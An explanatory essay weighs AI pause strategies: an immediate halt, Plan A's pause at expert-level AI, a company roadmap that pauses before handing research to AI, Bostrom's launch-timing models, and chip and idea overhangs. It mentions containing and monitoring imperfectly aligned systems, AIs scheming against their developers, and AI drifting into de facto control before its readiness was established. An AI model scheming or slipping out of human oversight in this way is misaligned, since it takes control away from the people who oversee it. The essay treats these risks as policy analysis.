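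A halt would also be simpler to run than Plan A. Under Plan A, regulators would have to keep judging whether the next increase in capability was safe, for dozens of companies over many years, and one lenient mistake could cause a catastrophe. Delaying a halt makes it harder to enforce, because chips spread and governments that realize what is at stake may build secret facilities.

The main difficulty with stopping now is how to use the time. Today's models can run many alignment experiments, and people could keep using them during a halt, so a halt now would sacrifice less than one in 2023. But people would have to do most of the conceptual work, possibly for decades. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A suggests using those decades to raise human intelligence. The group replies that a large increase across the whole population would take at least about 40 years,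 even if everything moved very quickly. A small number of enhanced people could arrive sooner, but they might just build superintelligence faster.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless calls Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. One Plan A author would be most sympathetic to a version that halts progress for at least three to five years and then advances AI capabilities more slowly than Plan A. That author still prefers Plan A, mainly because they see a 35 to 40 percent chance that an international deal would collapse or lose much of its force within five years. If a deal ended after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent that time working with steadily better AI, while those under Plan S would have had only old models.

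### Pausing at the level of top experts

Under Plan A, the United States and China set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. *Introducing Plan A* describes a push to train stronger systems in the early 2030s, then a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the best human experts. Around 2040, once both governments are very certain that the systems are aligned, the governments give the systems final control over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make everyday policy.

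Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the scenario, but 2040 is not a deadline. *Introducing Plan A* says that if the aligned systems needed until 2100 to be sure of the next step, people should give them that long. Rodriguez and Cox say the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment itself remained unsolved.

The plan stops at this level because expert-level systems would be similar enough to today's that current alignment methods might still mostly work. If those methods failed, the plan would rely on containment, which means keeping the systems in guarded data centres and monitoring them. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that containment would work, with enough care, for systems at the level of top experts, but not for a superintelligence.

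Extra time would yield far more research once aligned AIs could do the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could do it in a few years. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and may have to restart some training with a different design. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A.

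Forethought also wants extra time to come after AI systems can do research, because far more labour would then be available for safety. It thinks that developers could contain roughly human-level systems even if they were imperfectly aligned, or pay them as employers pay people. Forethought considers much shorter pauses than Plan A does, but the table shows why they could still be valuable. Three months at the top level would carry a risk of about 3 percent and yield 30 units of research, which is more than two years would yield at today's level.

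A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that anyone could maintain a pause with millions of expert-level systems at work, and expects superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. Plan A's limits on research are supposed to prevent this. But any system good enough to do the alignment research could also do the forbidden research, so inspectors would have to know what millions of AI workers were studying. A pause at today's level of capability would depend less on such inspections.

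### Stopping where AI could take over the research

The alignment roadmap that the AI Futures Project published with Plan A is written for a company with a short lead. The company would pause when its AI reached the lowest level of general ability needed to take over both AI development and safety research, and would use the time to prepare to hand over that work.

A company with so little time would waste some of it by pausing earlier, when its AI was less useful for safety work. The roadmap seems to assume that containment keeps the risk fairly low below this level. More capable AI may add little, because people would still have to understand the research before relying on it. In the example, if people could check only four units a month, the top and middle levels would each yield 96 usable units in two years, but the middle level would carry about a ninth of the risk.

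The roadmap also considers stopping earlier if containment seemed likely to fail before this level. But it argues that a company with a short lead would probably reduce the overall risk by accepting some danger on the way to it, because the company would then have more time to make the handoff safe. The roadmap favors going further if people could easily keep up with the research and the AI's own ability was the obstacle. Going further could also make sense if the company had very strong evidence that its systems were not scheming (secretly working against their developers). A company might also go further because it needs more capable AI for an alternative to the handoff, such as enhancing human intelligence, or because its safety team has no power to stop it.

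The roadmap predicts that companies will probably race past the right level despite this advice, then delay the formal handoff because they want to keep people involved. By then, the people nominally in charge would be too slow to follow what the systems were doing. The AI would in practice be in control, although nobody had established that it was ready.

A large lead is the most important exception for an international project. A developer with plenty of time needn't hurry to the handoff level and can also pause on the way there. In the example that starts at 50 percent, spending 15 months at the middle level and then nine at the top would give an overall risk of 26 percent, slightly lower than if all 24 months were spent at either level. If the earlier work also made the top level safer, halving the monthly risk there, the overall risk would fall to about 22 percent.

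### Counting the people who die waiting

If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, delaying it would also mean that people die who could have been saved. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and calculates which launch date would be best for people alive now.

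The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the yearly chance of dying that a healthy 20-year-old has, they would have about 1,400. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone would therefore raise life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

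Governments can also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom's next model assumes that this work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and finds the delay that maximises life expectancy:

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
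| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest worthwhile delays mostly occur when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. When it is very slow, waiting usually gains too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. When it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is no reason to wait longer.

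In the model's case with a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, safety work would lower the risk by two percentage points in the first year. But one person in 40 would die during that year, and four out of five of those people would have survived a launch at the start of it. This loss of two percentage points offsets the gain in safety, so a long wait isn't worthwhile.

This model overstates the harm of waiting. Deaths of 170,000 a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population, but the model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. It also spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are decades from old age. At a rate of 0.8 percent, the best delay in the same case would be about 11 years instead of eight months, or slightly less because the people now alive would be aging.

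Bostrom also considers when to wait. He assumes that safety work speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and get help from it. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for the next five. The first two periods, 1.3 years in total, would remove almost half the risk, and the last five years would remove less than a quarter of what was left. The best pause would be 1.3 years if the starting risk were 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it were 80 percent.

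If governments could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best strategy in the model would often be to hurry there and then pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles the roadmap's advice, but it depends on a burst of alignment progress that Bostrom assumes. The burst might be small if alignment requires an idea that takes many years to find.

The best length for a pause also depends on how much people benefit from AI while they wait. If death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI existed, before anyone launched it, the best pause in the 50 percent case would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a lower discount on future years, it would be almost 15. Plan A comes closer to this case than a halt does, because people would use expert-level AI throughout the pause. *Introducing Plan A* describes a future with cancer cures by 2035. Bostrom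 is less hopeful, because new medicines need long trials and then time to reach most of the world.

When the model includes imperfect safety tests, the best launch date depends on their results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the risk at launch from about 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results justify an earlier launch, though the risk is slightly higher. An international project could follow such a policy more easily than a competing company because it could keep waiting as long as its AI kept failing the tests.

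These results count only people alive now. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that this is the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

Counting future generations would change the answer greatly, because a delay does them little harm unless something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, and the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a delay of about 29 years would give humanity the best chance of surviving.

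### Chips and ideas that pile up during a pause

An early pause could also make later progress faster. If factories keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods, developers will have far more of both when the pause ends, and AI could leap ahead instead of improving steadily. This unused progress is usually called an overhang. In 2022, Grace listed the related argument that faster progress now might make later progress smoother and therefore safer. Bostrom adds that people would have had less practice living with weaker AI. In the worst case, he writes, a pause might last until dangerous systems could run on consumer hardware.

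Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if a deal broke down, developers might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, which could shrink years of remaining work to months. An early pause would then have given researchers more time with weak models but less with strong ones.

An overhang is much less dangerous if developers can't use it all at once. A single project could phase in the extra chips, so the objection applies mainly to an agreement that collapses. Plan A answers that governments would destroy the data centres built since the deal, which would return the race to roughly where it had been. But governments can't destroy ideas, so an agreement would also have to limit research while it lasted.

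Scher and colleagues would restrict research but let AI chips keep existing. They acknowledge the concern that this might let a country that breaks the agreement build a superintelligence quickly, but they accept the danger partly to make the agreement easier to adopt and partly so people can keep using existing AI.

Pausing later would not avoid the overhang. Plan A would pause when AI reaches the level of top experts, with much less work remaining before superintelligence, and would keep adding chips during the pause. If the deal collapsed then, developers would have more chips and millions of expert-level systems to do the research. The overhang is therefore a reason to control chips and research during any pause, but only a weak reason to pause late.

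An early pause could also use up political support. Bostrom warns that people might decide it had been pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help more. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks governments should start by "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to slow AI development if evidence shows that safety requires it. He expects this ability to matter even if AIs do most of the alignment research, because they would need time too. Scher and colleagues want to stop now because they doubt that anyone will recognise the danger soon enough to use that ability.
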